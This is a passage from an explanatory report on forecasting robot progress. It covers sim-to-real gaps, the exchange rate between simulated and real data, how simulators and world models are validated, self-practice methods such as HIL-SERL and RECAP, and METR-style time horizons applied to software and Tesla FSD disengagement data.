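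Akkaya and colleagues also tested the block again, and their results show that a simulated score can poorly predict a real one. The last column is calculated from their averages, and each real-world average comes from ten trials.

| Policy for turning the block | Rotations in simulation | Rotations on the real hand | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 | 43% |
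| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 12% |
| Hand-chosen randomisation, 2019 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 6% |
| Automatic randomisation, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 33% |
| Automatic randomisation, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 69% |

The policies in the third and fourth rows did about equally well in simulation, but one managed five times as many real rotations as the other. The 2018 policy got much worse though it was unchanged, presumably because the team had since modified both the hand and the simulator. A sim-to-real gap measured on one robot may therefore not hold even for the same robot a year later.

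Simulated experience grew about 130-fold between the two projects. Epoch AI estimates that their training compute grew only fourfold, from 2.2 × 10²⁰ to 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but its estimates exclude the compute used to run simulations. The 13,000 years of simulated experience accumulated over months of changes to the simulator and the policy, so a single training run without those changes would have needed less.

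These results are old, but the method is still in use. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls reinforcement learning in simulation the "workhorse" for turning objects in the hand, a skill that is hard to demonstrate. The DeXtreme project ran the simulated copies on graphics chips and used a different hand. In another project, Visual Dexterity, the hand faced downwards and turned unfamiliar shapes. More recent work has used real-world recordings, which the robot collects by itself, to learn how each joint behaves.

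Language models now do some of the setup. According to the survey, Eureka wrote scoring rules that beat experts' rules in 83% of 29 simulated environments. Its successor, DrEureka, also chose the ranges for domain randomisation and matched human choices on dexterous manipulation.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Simulated training has worked well for legged robots, as Ai and colleagues showed with a single policy for many robot bodies. A walking robot mainly touches the ground, its manufacturer knows its weight and dimensions, and it can often correct a slightly misplaced foot with the next step.

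Most of a room stays still while a robot navigates it, so developers can scan the room in 3D and use the copy for training. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, explain that manipulation is harder to simulate because the robot keeps changing the scene, and slight differences in its actions can decide the outcome. But they also cite earlier work in which navigation policies learned to exploit flaws in the simulator.

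Friction shows why small errors matter in manipulation. A gripper that presses on a glass from two sides with force N can hold the glass's weight W only if

2μN ≥ W,

where μ is the coefficient of friction. If real friction is 30% lower than simulated friction, the gripper has to press 43% harder. Randomising friction teaches a policy to press hard enough for the most slippery case, which is fine for a wooden block but may crush a strawberry. The blogger ameliakmichael notes that friction is hard to simulate accurately, so laboratories usually combine simulated training with real data for delicate contact tasks.

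Randomisation also covers only the effects someone thought to include. OpenAI's robot hand never completed more than a few rotations in a row with a sphere. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this was because they had not randomised the settings for rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to details missing from the model, such as screw holes in the hand.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a shirt can bend almost anywhere, so describing its shape takes many more. Simulation can still be useful, as the *FoldNet++* shirt-folding policy showed.

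Differences in appearance are easier to overcome. Without randomisation, OpenAI's vision network for the Rubik's cube misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

### How much real data simulation replaces

An exchange rate between simulated and real data would tell a forecaster how much simulation is worth. Suppose a policy needs R₀ real demonstrations to reach a certain success rate, but only R₁ when it also trains on S simulated ones. The exchange rate is then

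e = (R₀ − R₁) / S.

As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 simulated demonstrations cut the number of real ones needed from 200 to 50, about 67 simulated demonstrations replace each real one. Even at that rate, simulation would save money if simulated demonstrations cost almost nothing.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) comes close to measuring such a rate. The researchers trained a robot to open a drawer using different numbers of real demonstrations, up to 200. They compared imitation of only real demonstrations, imitation of both real and simulated demonstrations, and RL-Co, which adds reinforcement learning in simulation. Adding simulated demonstrations made imitation improve faster as the number of real ones grew. RL-Co matched or outperformed both alternatives with far fewer real demonstrations.

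Simulation therefore replaced a substantial share of the real data for this task. Calculating e would require including in S the simulated attempts that RL-Co used for trial and error. A drawer is rigid and moves in only one direction, so the saving may be smaller for cloth or cables.

Simulated data can help without being very realistic. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found substantial benefits even when the simulated data differed noticeably from the real data, and reported that varied simulations helped policies handle unseen real situations. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding about the value of variety, which is easy to generate in a simulator.

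The rate is unlikely to stay constant as developers add simulation. If the simulator models friction incorrectly, more simulated data will eventually stop helping and e will fall towards zero. If co-training instead reaches a success rate that no tested amount of real data reaches alone, R₀ is unknown and the experiment gives only a lower limit for e. A published exchange rate therefore needs to include the task, the target success rate and the amount of simulation.

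### Checking a simulator against real robots

When simulation is used as a test, the policies are usually trained on real data and only the rollouts are simulated. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes that copy the real scenes in which two common robots had already been tested. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to the real ones. They also tuned the simulated arm until recorded commands moved it along the same path as the real arm.

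They then compared simulated and real scores using two statistics. Pearson's correlation r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, with 1 meaning perfectly. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how badly the simulator misranks policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ.

Here N is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of real rollouts. If the simulator swaps only the first two, the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. If it ranks the best policy last but orders the other two correctly, the MMRV is 0.35.

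Across three tasks for a Google robot and six policies, SIMPLER averaged an r of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. Prediction error on recorded demonstrations did much worse, at 0.308 and 0.375, which supports Cowling's doubts about using it to compare policies. When Li and colleagues randomised the simulator's appearance and averaged the results, r was 0.778 and MMRV was 0.143. Such variation is useful in training, but it made the simulator a poorer test. Some policies were extremely sensitive to appearance. Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours but succeeded in 29.3% of rollouts with one of the matched versions.

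A simulated test that works well for one group of policies may not work well for the next. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER's results matched human-run tests less closely than those of an automated system using a real robot. SIMPLER also can't test policies that rely on a wrist camera, as many recent ones do.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address the camera problem by reconstructing the whole scene in 3D from a short video. Setting up a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. They tested policies including π0 and π0.5 in six real scenes and in simulated copies. The correlation (r) between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. The simulated scores correlated at 0.98 with real scores from RoboArena. On the saturated LIBERO benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance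 ranged from poor to good.

To get these correlations, Jain and colleagues had to fine-tune each policy before the simulated tests, using about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes to get it used to the simulator's images. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much fine-tuning also lowered it. All the test tasks involved rigid objects. Jain and colleagues say soft objects and complex contact are still difficult for simulators, so PolaRiS does not entirely replace real tests.

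High correlations can also mislead when there are few policies. With only four policies in a scene, an r of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from below zero to nearly 1. Consistent results across six scenes make a coincidence less likely, but they don't show how the simulator would rank a new type of policy. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that r is unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and recommends reporting Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rankings, together with MMRV.

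Pooling tasks can produce a misleadingly high correlation too. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates r over 16 combinations of method and task. If some tasks are easy and others hard in both simulation and reality, r can be high even when simulated results don't help predict which method is better in reality. *H2RBench* guards against this by also calculating MMRV within each task.

Most importantly for forecasting, r does not measure whether a simulator gets the absolute success rate right. A simulator that halved every real score would have a perfect r of 1 and an MMRV of 0, but it would show a robot that succeeds 90% of the time as succeeding only 45% of the time.

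A simulator can still reduce the number of real rollouts that a test needs. If testers use the same starting positions in simulation and on the real robot, and the individual outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then unlimited simulated rollouts reduce the number of real rollouts needed for a given precision to 1 − ρ² times the original number. Telling a 90% success rate from 95% takes 430 real rollouts per policy, which would fall to about 320 with a ρ of 0.5 and about 80 with a ρ of 0.9. The r of 0.9 for PolaRiS can't be used as ρ, because it is a correlation between average scores rather than individual outcomes.

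### World models as test environments

A world model replaces the physics engine with a network that has learned from video to predict what usually happens next. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a version of the video generator Veo 2 fine-tuned on robot recordings. Given images of a real scene and the policy's planned movements, the model generates the camera views that would follow. The policy responds to these views, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then judges whether the robot succeeded.

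The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks. The model ranked the versions accurately under familiar conditions. The team then edited the starting images to change the background, add small or large toys as distractions, or replace the target object. They recreated these changes on a real table. For the strongest version, the model correctly predicted that a new target object would hurt performance the most. Predicted and real success rates under these changes had an r of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06.

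The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, however, so they can't be used directly as estimates of reliability. The model also simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Errors like this can produce successes that physics would not allow. A physics engine moves a cup only if something pushes or lifts it, but a world model may show the cup rising even when the gripper missed it by a centimetre, because in most recordings cups rise after a gripper closes. Jain and colleagues found severe problems of this general kind in an open world model called Ctrl-World. The model often invented events when the robot touched objects, which made the videos hard to score. Its MMRV was 0.22.

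World models are useful for rehearsing dangerous situations. In one of Google DeepMind's generated scenes, a policy told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, a policy closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both failures with real props. A test like this can be valuable even if its predicted success rates are wrong, because it only has to reveal mistakes that a robot might make.

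Training in a world model is riskier than testing in one. Developers can use a world model to generate training data, as Nvidia did for GR00T N1, or let a policy practise inside it by trial and error. With trial and error, reinforcement learning rewards whatever the model shows as a success, so the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as the navigation policies did with flaws in their simulators. A high score in the world model used for training is therefore weak evidence of real ability. The same applies to physics simulators when one system produces both the training scenes and the tests, as *SimFoundry* (2026) does automatically. The main safeguard is to compare simulated scores with real ones, which *SimFoundry* also does.

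### Counting simulated experience in a forecast

Forecasters should count simulated experience separately from real data. OpenAI used 13,000 years of simulated experience to train only one hand to handle one puzzle. That is about 114 million hours, more than 200 times the 500,000 hours that Generalist reported for GEN-1, and would fill 13% of Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap.

To combine the two kinds of data in a scaling law, a forecaster can convert simulated demonstrations at the measured exchange rate:

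effective demonstrations = R + e · S,

where R is the number of real demonstrations. Suppose a policy fails in 30% of rollouts after 10,000 real demonstrations, and its developer adds a million simulated ones. At the invented rate of 67 to 1, the effective total rises only 2.5-fold. With Sartor and Thompson's mean exponent of 0.276 and no error floor, the error rate falls to about 23%. Counting each simulated demonstration as a real one would have predicted 8%.

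Simulated test scores need a separate discount to estimate real performance. OpenAI's block-manipulation policies retained between 6% and 69% of their simulated performance on the real robot hand, so a discount measured on one system can't be applied safely to another. A forecaster needs real-world trials of the same policy on the same robot, preferably on several tasks, and should repeat the comparison when either the policy or the robot changes. Without those trials, simulated scores can at best support a claim about which policy is better.

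The exchange rate is worth tracking from year to year, using the same tasks, robot and target success rate. If e rose steadily, forecasts based on operators' hours would be too pessimistic. The rate could rise for drawers and rigid objects long before it does for shirts and cables, so each type of object needs its own measurement. A sudden jump would be an early sign that general AI models had learned to build much more realistic simulators, as ameliakmichael suggests they might.

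## Robots that improve through their own practice

Practice on a real robot avoids the sim-to-real gap, because the robot learns with the same cloth, cables and grippers it will use at work. But practice is slow, because each attempt takes as long as the task itself and someone usually has to put everything back afterwards. Progress therefore depends on how much a robot learns from each attempt and how many attempts it can make without help.

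### The practice loop

In self-practice, the robot attempts the task, a person or a program judges the result, someone resets the scene, a computer updates the policy, and the cycle repeats.

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) ran almost the whole cycle without people in *QT-Opt* by choosing a convenient task. Seven robot arms at Google practised grasping about 1,000 different objects, making more than 580,000 attempts over several weeks. After each attempt, the robot dropped whatever it had lifted, and software judged the grasp by checking the camera images for a change. The drop also put the object back within reach. The system learned to estimate how likely each possible movement was to lead to a successful grasp, which let it keep learning from attempts by older versions of the policy. The final policy grasped objects it had never seen in 96% of attempts. It also learned, without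 demonstrations, to nudge objects into better positions and to grasp again after a slip.

*RoboCat* (2023), from Google DeepMind, describes a loop for learning new tasks. The team fine-tuned a general policy on demonstrations of one task, used the resulting specialist to generate more data, and retrained the general policy on all the data. On all four tasks tested, this worked better than training the general policy with the demonstrations alone. The retrained policy usually matched or beat the specialists that had produced its data.

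Since then, developers have applied the loop to longer tasks, such as making espresso, in which judging and resetting are harder.

### What limits each step

Most tasks have no check for success as simple as dropping an object. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate image classifier to recognise success at each task. For each classifier, they needed about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes to collect. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate.

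That accuracy is adequate for a policy that fails often but poor for one that rarely fails. Suppose a detector misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures. When a policy succeeds 90% of the time, about a third of the failures the detector reports are false alarms. That share rises to 84% at a success rate of 99%, and to 98% at 99.9%.

Sometimes the camera views do not show whether a robot has succeeded. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) could not tell from any camera view whether a simulated peg had reached the end of its socket. They added a reward bonus for when the peg was fully inserted, which is easy in a simulator but would require an extra sensor on a real robot.

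General AI models may eventually take over some of the judging. Anthropic reports that newer models are better at recognising when a robot policy's next action will fail. Putting these models in charge of a policy still lowers performance on average, though the strongest ones help with tasks the policy can't do alone.

Resetting a task between attempts can take as long as the attempt itself. Luo and colleagues' policies needed an average of 5.4 seconds per task, so a five-second reset would nearly halve the number of attempts per hour. Some tasks allow a scripted reset, in which the robot moves the object back itself, but others need a person. Rivière and Denain note that many robot demonstrations appear to depend on extensive resets, which would not be available to a customer.

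Safety restricts what a robot can try. Reinforcement learning relies on some random variation in the robot's actions, and a random push can break a circuit board. Luo and colleagues used a low-level controller that limited the robot's movements during contact. But a robot that only tries small variations will rarely discover a completely different way to do the task, so it needs a starting policy that already works some of the time.

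Updating the policy can also make it worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success rates could fall if practice continued after they peaked, probably because the policy was learning to satisfy an imperfect reward. A developer therefore needs a separate test to decide when to stop.

### Practice with human corrections

In HIL-SERL, a method from Luo and colleagues, an operator usually records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it needs correcting. Corrections are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves. They should be short, because if the operator keeps finishing the task, the system overestimates how well the robot's own actions lead to success.

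Practice took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks, which included installing computer parts, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Fitting a timing belt took six hours. Every policy reached a measured success rate of 100%, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data. Tasks took an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 seconds for the imitation policies. For inserting a memory card, these gains come to about 750 successful insertions an hour instead of 126, assuming failures take as long as successes and resets take no time.

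The lower figures come from separate imitation policies, so they do not show how well the same policy performed before practice. The robot assembled the whole shelf in 10 of 10 trials, but a perfect score in so few trials is consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%.

Luo and colleagues varied the gripper's starting position, so the policies can cope if the target moves. But they trained a separate policy for each task, and the main results cover only the parts the robot had practised with. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for learning the whole task by trial and error and for not explicitly addressing changes in what the camera sees. *ReF-HIL* (2026) aims to learn more from each correction. It starts with 20 demonstrations and is tested on five real tasks, including long ones with soft objects.

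### Practice that the robot judges itself

Ghasemipour and colleagues, whose project at Google DeepMind ended in April 2024, reduced the need for human attention. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to imitate demonstrations and also to predict d, the number of time steps left until the goal. The reward for an action is the fall in that prediction:

reward = d(before the action) − d(after the action).

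If the model predicts 40 remaining steps before a push and 37 after it, the robot gets 3 points for the push. When the predicted number of remaining steps is close to zero, the system counts the attempt as a success. Nobody has to write a scoring rule or label the attempts.

The team tested this on robots that pushed coloured blocks around a table in response to instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". One person supervised three or four robots for about 20 hours, mainly to put back fallen blocks and shuffle the table. This produced about 60 to 80 robot hours of practice, whereas teleoperation needs one person per robot. The success rate rose from about 62% to about 87%. The results do not include the number of tasks completed per hour.

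In a simulated version, the team compared practice with more demonstrations. Eight times as many demonstrations raised success from 45% to 60%, while practice that added 10% to the robot's time raised it to 75%. The gain from demonstrations implies a scaling exponent of about 0.15. At that rate, reaching 75% would take roughly 170 times the original number of demonstrations. Two data points are too few to estimate the exponent reliably, but the advantage of practice is large.

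The robots also practised with a plastic banana, which was missing from their training data and tends to spin when pushed. Success rose from 63% to 85% in about eight hours on two robots. This shows that a robot can practise with a new object without new demonstrations, but not that practice with one object improves performance with another. The best evidence for such transfer is preliminary. Practice at moving blocks to other blocks also seemed to help with other instructions, such as moving a block to a particular place.

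### π∗0.6 and RECAP

Physical Intelligence applied practice to much longer tasks. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model and its training method, RECAP. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and a teleoperator corrects the robot during some attempts. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many time steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.

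RECAP then calculates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better things went than expected. In attempts that have not ended, this is

advantage = steps expected before − steps expected after − steps taken.

Suppose the value function predicts that a task will take 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is +50. RECAP labels actions "positive" if their advantage is above a chosen threshold and "negative" otherwise, except that human corrections are always labelled "positive". The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the label "positive", which makes it favour the kind of action that went well.

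The table gives the amount of practice for each task. The robot hours are upper bounds calculated from the time limits in the tests, assuming practice used the same limits. They are totals across all the robots and exclude time spent on resets.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Robot hours, at most | Successful completions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 33 | up by about 50% |
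| Fold varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 102 | more than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 414 | 429 | 47 | more than doubled |
| Assemble and label a box | 1,200 | 720 | 320 | doubled |

Practice roughly halved the failure rate for espresso and varied laundry. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second, so a developer who stopped after the first would have concluded that practice did not work.

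In a narrower test, a robot trained with RECAP succeeded in folding a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. According to the main text, the training used no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections. The test is therefore weak evidence that robots can remove a fault entirely by themselves. The T-shirts and shorts task is a better example, though people still labelled the results and reset the scene. Corrections had become difficult in that task because the policy was nearly as fast as the expert.

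There is less evidence on transfer to new settings. π∗0.6 folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, but Amin and colleagues give no success rate for that run. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

### How much practice a fleet could provide

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for 20 hours a day, and each makes 30 attempts an hour including resets (the fleet size and attempt rate are invented). Then

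1,000 robots × 20 hours × 30 attempts × 365 days = 219 million attempts a year.

This fleet would make 600,000 attempts a day, more than the QT-Opt robots made in several weeks. Each gripper would make 219,000 attempts a year, so wear would gradually change the robot the policy controls. If a task took ten minutes, like the longest box attempts, the fleet's yearly total would fall to about 44 million attempts.

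The number of failures depends on how good the robots already are:

| Success rate | Failures a year, 1,000 robots | Failures a day, 10 robots | Time for 10 robots to collect 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21.9 million | 600 | 1.7 days |
| 99% | 2.19 million | 60 | 17 days |
| 99.9% | 219,000 | 6 | 167 days |

A simple model shows how this slows learning. Let e be the error rate and n the number of attempts, and suppose each failure reduces the error rate by a fixed fraction c. Failures occur at rate e, so the error rate falls by c · e² per attempt. This gives

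1/e = 1/e₀ + c · n,

where e₀ is the starting error rate. If 1,000 failures are enough to halve the error rate (another invented figure), c is about 0.0007. Ten robots would then go from 90% to 99% success in 22 days, from 99% to 99.9% in another seven months, and from 99.9% to 99.99% in about six more years. A fleet of 1,000 would do the last stage in 22 days.

Over many attempts, the model becomes a power law with an exponent of 1. This implies much faster improvement than the mean exponent of 0.276 that Sartor and Thompson found for data, and it is probably too optimistic at high reliability. Early failures may come from a few common causes, such as a poor grasp, and later ones from many rare causes. If a 0.1% error rate came from 100 equally common causes, ten robots would encounter each cause only once every 17 days, and learning to avoid one would do little to prevent the others.

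A robot can still learn to work faster from successful attempts. RECAP distinguishes fast folds from slow ones, and the second round of practice on T-shirts mainly increased throughput. A robot's output per hour may therefore keep rising after its success rate has nearly stopped improving.

### Does deployment start a cycle of improvement?

Many robotics companies hope to fund practice through deployment. Working robots produce data that improves the policy, and better robots attract more customers, whose robots produce more data. As with demonstrations, the error rate keeps halving at a steady pace only if the supply of attempts grows exponentially. In the model above, a fleet that doubles every year eventually halves its error rate about once a year.

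Of these studies, the box-assembly experiment comes closest to a working cycle. Amin and colleagues collected the data in the factory where the robots would work, and two rounds of practice doubled throughput. But the robots needed hundreds of corrected attempts, and the researchers did not test whether better performance brought in more customers or robots.

Commercial deployments such as Ambi's parcel sorters and DYNA's towel folders already produce enormous amounts of data, and some are very reliable. But the published figures don't compare successive versions of a policy on the same test, so they don't show how much of that reliability came from deployment data rather than from other possible causes, such as better grippers or a simpler workspace. Fleet size is also a poor guide, since most of the more than one million robotic units Amazon has deployed have limited autonomy.

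Sceptics reply that a robot repeating one task soon stops seeing anything new. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoid robots that plug connectors into battery packs. More of that work may make the robots better at it, but it will teach them little about laundry. Lin and colleagues' policies levelled off at about 50 demonstrations, and a robot making 30 attempts an hour with one object in one place would pass that number in less than two hours.

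This objection is strong against the idea that narrow deployments will produce general-purpose robots, but weaker against the idea that they will make robots reliable at one task, because repetition reveals rare failures. One task can also include a lot of variety. QT-Opt's robots practised only grasping, but with about 1,000 objects, and the policy worked on new ones. Similarly, 1,000 laundry robots in 1,000 homes would encounter far more variety than 1,000 in one laundry.

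New skills still come mainly from people. The designer of the household challenges that Physical Intelligence's robots attempted told Scientific American that operators demonstrate each task hundreds of times. Rivière and Denain add that the company collected less than nine hours of data for most of these tasks. The robots' average success rate was 52%, which is about where practice becomes useful, because they would have plenty of both successes and failures to compare. Improvement through practice is therefore most plausible for tasks that people have already taught a robot to do moderately well.

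### Measurements that would show faster progress

The most direct measurement is how much the error rate falls per 1,000 practice attempts, on a fixed test with the same robot and base model. Developers should report it separately at 90%, 99% and 99.9% success. In the simple model, going from 99% to 99.9% takes ten times as many attempts as going from 90% to 99%. If robots began to need only two or three times as many, forecasts based on the simple model would be too pessimistic.

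Human time per robot hour matters just as much, and it should include time spent on labeling, corrections and resets. Ghasemipour and colleagues had one person for every three or four robots. *ReF-HIL* records human intervention alongside success and speed, which would make its results easier to compare with later work. If one person were enough for a hundred robots, and the robots still learned as much from each attempt, practice would cost much less.

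To measure transfer, researchers would test the policy before and after practice, using objects and homes that were not part of the practice. Companies could measure transfer from deployment by testing each new version on an unchanged set of tasks, including some that no customer uses the robots for. If scores on those tasks rose as the fleet grew, and rose less when the company left the fleet's data out of training, the deployment cycle would be improving the robots' general ability.

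## Task time horizons applied to driving and manipulation

Robots' success rates with shirts, cables and drawers come from separate tests, so a forecaster can't combine them into one trend. A time horizon puts different tasks on a common scale, the time a skilled human needs to complete them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, developed the measure for software work and has since applied it to driving and, very tentatively, to robot arms.

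### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the script from a list of files. The longest took eight hours or more. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and the team fitted a logistic curve to its results:

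p = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the model's probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the two fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's average β for software is about 0.6, so that factor is about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks. If β is close to zero, task length hardly affects success and the horizon means very little.

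A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one two-hour task to another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

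### The software trend and its ceiling

The trend comes from plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks and got 196.5 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Poleg, in *Old/New*, cites later fits of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, so the correction changed the doubling times little.

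The growth rate is more certain than any single model's time horizon. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, but choosing harder ones would lower every model's score together, so the growth rate would change little. Still, changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

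Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the 2025 trend depended on just 14 tasks in the range that mattered most. It adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four, and that the logistic fit turned these results into a horizon of 59 minutes. Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A robotics forecaster who borrows the recent software trend should therefore not assume that reliable measurements exist beyond 16 hours.

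### METR's comparison across nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested whether other fields showed similar trends, using published scores from nine benchmarks instead of new experiments. METR could estimate both h and β for benchmarks that reported results separately for easy and hard tasks. If a benchmark reported only an overall percentage, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and searched for the h that would produce that percentage.

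Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics contests and science questions, and the horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tests of operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

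The computer-use result is encouraging for robotics because it shows a field can start far behind and still improve quickly. But METR studied very few fields with short horizons, and says it doesn't know whether such fields tend to catch up or stagnate. It also suspects that researchers build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is across all work.

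### How driving distance becomes a horizon

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers the car while the driver supervises. A disengagement happens when the driver takes over. METR took its figures from a website that collects volunteers' records of disengagements. METR converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

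If failures occur at a constant rate, with an average time k between them, the probability of driving for time t without one is e^(−t/k). This equals 50% when

t = k · ln 2 ≈ 0.69k.

For example, Fortune (2025) reported in July that FSD version 13.2.9 went about 340 miles between critical disengagements. If half the miles are city and half are highway, METR's speeds average 40 miles per hour, so 340 miles takes 8.5 hours and the 50% horizon is about 5.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a similar horizon on software tasks later that year. Yet a car that needs a driver to take over for safety every 8.5 hours is far from ready to drive unsupervised.

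METR names two main problems with its Tesla trend. Owners may use FSD only where they expect it to work, which would inflate the distances. More seriously, Tesla was probably far behind Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell what the claims meant, and Waymo doesn't publish the data METR needed. The 20-month figure therefore describes Tesla's approach, not the most advanced autonomous driving.

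### Newer driving data

The same volunteer data now extends to June 2026. The FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement as critical if it involves safety, such as avoiding a collision or running a red light. In a personal blog post, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted results for one well-recorded version from each software generation. The horizons in this table follow from the distances he extracted and METR's assumptions about speed and the mix of roads.

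| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 | 2.2 hours | 2 minutes |
| 11.4.4 | 208 | 3.6 hours | 3 minutes |
| 12.6.4 | 209 | 3.6 hours | 3 minutes |
| 13.2.9 | 395 | 6.8 hours | 6 minutes |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | 18 hours | 16 minutes |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 | 34 hours | 29 minutes |

Roth fits a doubling time of 0.97 years (about 12 months), giving more weight to recent versions. That is much shorter than METR's 20 months, but the two are not directly comparable because METR also balanced city and highway miles. Roth's last row includes the version in the row above it, so it is not an independent measurement. Without that row, the series contains 3.0 doublings instead of 3.9.

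Estimates of the distance between rare failures are also unstable. The early estimate for version 14.1 was 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, based on a few drives, and it then fell sharply, mostly because more data came in. The figure for version 13.2.9 also changed, from the 340 miles that Fortune reported to 395 in Roth's data. By 2026, 76% of the tracker's individual driver records for version 14 contained no critical disengagement.

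The mix of roads can change the result even if the software stays the same. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported 40 miles per critical intervention in city driving alone, up from 21. If a hypothetical car failed every 500 miles in cities and every 5,000 on highways, raising the share of city driving from 36% to 42% would cut its average distance between failures by 11%. Tesla's own mix shifted by that amount between its safety reports of November 2025 and October 2026, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company.

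Drivers also have a new incentive not to take over, because Tesla now displays how far they have gone without doing so. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes owners who tolerate minor mistakes, or force the car to stop without taking over, to preserve their streaks. This reluctance could account for some of the recent growth in miles per disengagement.

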